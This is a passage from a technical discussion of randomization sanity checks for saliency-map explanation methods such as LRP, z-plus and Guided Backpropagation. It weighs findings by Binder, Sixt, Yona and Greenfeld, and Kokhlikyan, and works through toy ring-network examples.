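The theorem limits the size of the contributions but not their sign. In the two-layer ring network with the input (3, 2, 0), changing the logit's weights to −1, 0.5 and 0.5 changes the LRP-0 relevances of the hidden units from (4, 0.25, −0.25) to (−4, 0.25, 0.25). Hidden unit 1, the most active, still has the largest relevance in magnitude, as the theorem leads us to expect, but both non-zero scores in the heatmap turn from positive to negative. Large activations preserve a signed heatmap roughly as a bright image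 preserves the outline in gradient times input. Binder and colleagues say that the test misjudges explanations most when it ignores the signs.

### How the task and the model affect the test

How much a heatmap should change also depends on what the network has learned to do. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a random network may respond to the outline of a handwritten digit, which a trained MNIST classifier should also use. The two networks' heatmaps can then look alike because each correctly shows what its network responds to.

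They therefore designed tasks in which the correct heatmap differs from whatever stands out in the image:

- In one task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion.
- In another, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network identified the digit and another the addition, both with 99% accuracy.
- For photographs, they placed two small ImageNet pictures together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the one from a certain group of classes determined the label. A fine-tuned ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy.

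On all three tasks, Guided Backpropagation gave visibly different heatmaps for the trained and the random network. On the task with the espresso and the baboon, the trained network's heatmap marked only the espresso, while the heatmaps for the random network and for a pretrained ResNet-18 without the fine-tuning marked both pictures.

Yona and Greenfeld express the idea as an average over tasks:

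$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big[S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big]\,P(T=t\mid X=x).$$

Here $S$ is the heatmap, $M_t$ is the network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is the random network. They describe the task as a confounder, because it determines both the trained network and the images. That description is doubtful, since the test compares two networks on the same image, and holding the image fixed already blocks the confounding path. They are still right in practice that a heatmap that stays the same on one task may change on another.

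Their experiments provide less evidence about the upper layers. They compared trained networks with entirely random ones, so the lower layers differed too, and a method that ignored everything above the lower layers could still pass. They also tested only the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation, and showed example heatmaps rather than similarity scores. To test the upper layers, one could freeze a network's lower layers, train one set of upper layers to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape, and compare the heatmaps. Given rank-one convergence, z-plus should produce nearly the same heatmap for both.

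Having more objects in the image doesn't seem to be enough to change the outcome. Binder and colleagues repeated their cascade on a network fine-tuned for MSCOCO, whose photographs often show several kinds of object, and got results very similar to those on ImageNet. However, this network had started from ImageNet weights, and they explained only the class it rated most probable.

Random weights can also add noise. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured infidelity, the error in using a heatmap's scores to predict how small changes to the input affect the output. For Integrated Gradients on an Inception network, the average over ten images was 2.8 before randomization and 0.06 with a random classifier. It rose to 12.7 million after the cascade reached two more groups of layers. They suggest that random weights make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier, depending on how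 the weights are drawn. Infidelity also grows with the size of the network's outputs, so the increase may partly reflect larger logits. On BERT, infidelity stayed practically zero throughout the cascade.

### What each side's tests can show

The three preservation arguments set a minimum similarity for every faithful method, but they don't explain why some methods stay far above it. Like LRP, gradient times input assigns no relevance to ignored pixels, adds up over skip connections and favours large contributions. Yet it was among the methods whose heatmaps changed most in Binder and colleagues' own cascade. Its difference from LRP must come from something else, such as noise in the gradient or convergence in the LRP rules.

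The random-logit test and the CSC measurements by Sixt and colleagues help separate these causes because neither randomizes any weights. The activations stay the same, so the results cannot come from behaviour that a network partly preserves after randomization.

| Test | What the experimenter changes | Could preserved behaviour explain similar heatmaps? |
|---|---|---|
| Single-layer randomization | The weights of one layer | Yes, especially with skip connections |
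| Cascading randomization | All weights above a certain layer | Partly |
| Random logit | The class to explain | No |
| CSC | The relevance vector | No |

One could try to extend Binder and colleagues' reasoning to these tests, since both backward passes share the same lower layers and the same strongly active units. But shared activations alone don't align two vectors. Suppose that the relevances are $a_iu_i$ in one pass and $a_iv_i$ in the other, where $a_i$ are the shared activations and $u_i$ and $v_i$ are independent random numbers with mean zero. The expected dot product is

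$$\sum_i a_i^2\,E[u_i]\,E[v_i]=0,$$

so the cosine similarity should be around 0, however unequal the activations are. Yet in the same networks the vectors aligned under the usual alpha-beta settings and not under LRP-0, so the backward rule must cause the difference.

This comparison is an inference from the two sets of experiments, because neither side appears to have published a reply on the point. Binder and colleagues, who wrote later, cite Sixt and colleagues for the proposal to discard methods that do badly under randomization, but don't address CSC or the random-logit test in their argument.

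The two sides also partly judge different methods. Sixt and colleagues' theorem covers LRP with the z-plus rule in every layer. Binder and colleagues show VGG-16 heatmaps from a composite that uses LRP-0 in the dense layers, the gamma rule in the convolutional layers (with $\gamma$ falling from 1 to 0.01), and the $z^{\mathcal B}$ rule at the input. For ResNet-34, they used alpha-beta in the convolutional layers and the epsilon rule in the dense layer. Such composites let signed relevance through at the top, so their behaviour neither confirms nor refutes the result for z-plus.

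The two groups describe much the same result for composites. Binder and colleagues saw the same details return after randomization, sometimes as positive evidence and sometimes as negative. These details resemble the locally scaled image structure that Sixt and colleagues reported. Sixt and colleagues attribute this structure to convergence in the convolutional layers, while Binder and colleagues attribute it to what the lower layers detect.

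An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. After randomizing the upper layers, one could cover small patches of the image and record how much the new logit changes. If the important patches are largely the same as before, the heatmap should stay similar. If they have moved but the heatmap hasn't, the rule has lost information. This would also measure how much a heatmap should change, replacing the assumption that it should change completely. None of the studies discussed here ran this experiment.

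Binder and colleagues wrote in their preprint that people often overestimate the test, but the abstract of their conference version says only that it "can be overinterpreted" as a primary criterion. The milder claim fits their evidence better. A moderately similar heatmap after randomization isn't a failure in itself, but the preservation arguments don't justify a method that gives nearly the same heatmap for a cat and a dog.

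### Randomizing from the bottom up

Binder and colleagues suggest that randomizing from the bottom layer up might be more realistic than from the top down, because it removes the strongly activated features their theorem depends on. But a network with random early layers and trained later ones is hardly more plausible than the reverse, and nobody would deploy either.

The bottom-up version also tests something different. Overwriting the first layer changes the activations in every layer above it and the matrix that carries relevance down to the pixels. So even a method that ignores all the upper layers would normally pass, just as it could pass the smoothed and efficient tests.

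In the ten-layer ring network with the input (1, 1, 1), the z-plus heatmap for class 1 is (0.335, 0.331, 0.335). Suppose the experimenter changes the weights of the first two units in the bottom layer to (1, −0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0.5, −0.5) and leaves the third unit alone. Every activation is still 1, but the heatmap becomes (0.554, 0.110, 0.336). By the standard of the bottom-up test, z-plus is clearly sensitive to the weights. But the new heatmap for class 2 is (0.557, 0.111, 0.332), which a viewer couldn't distinguish from the new one for class 1.
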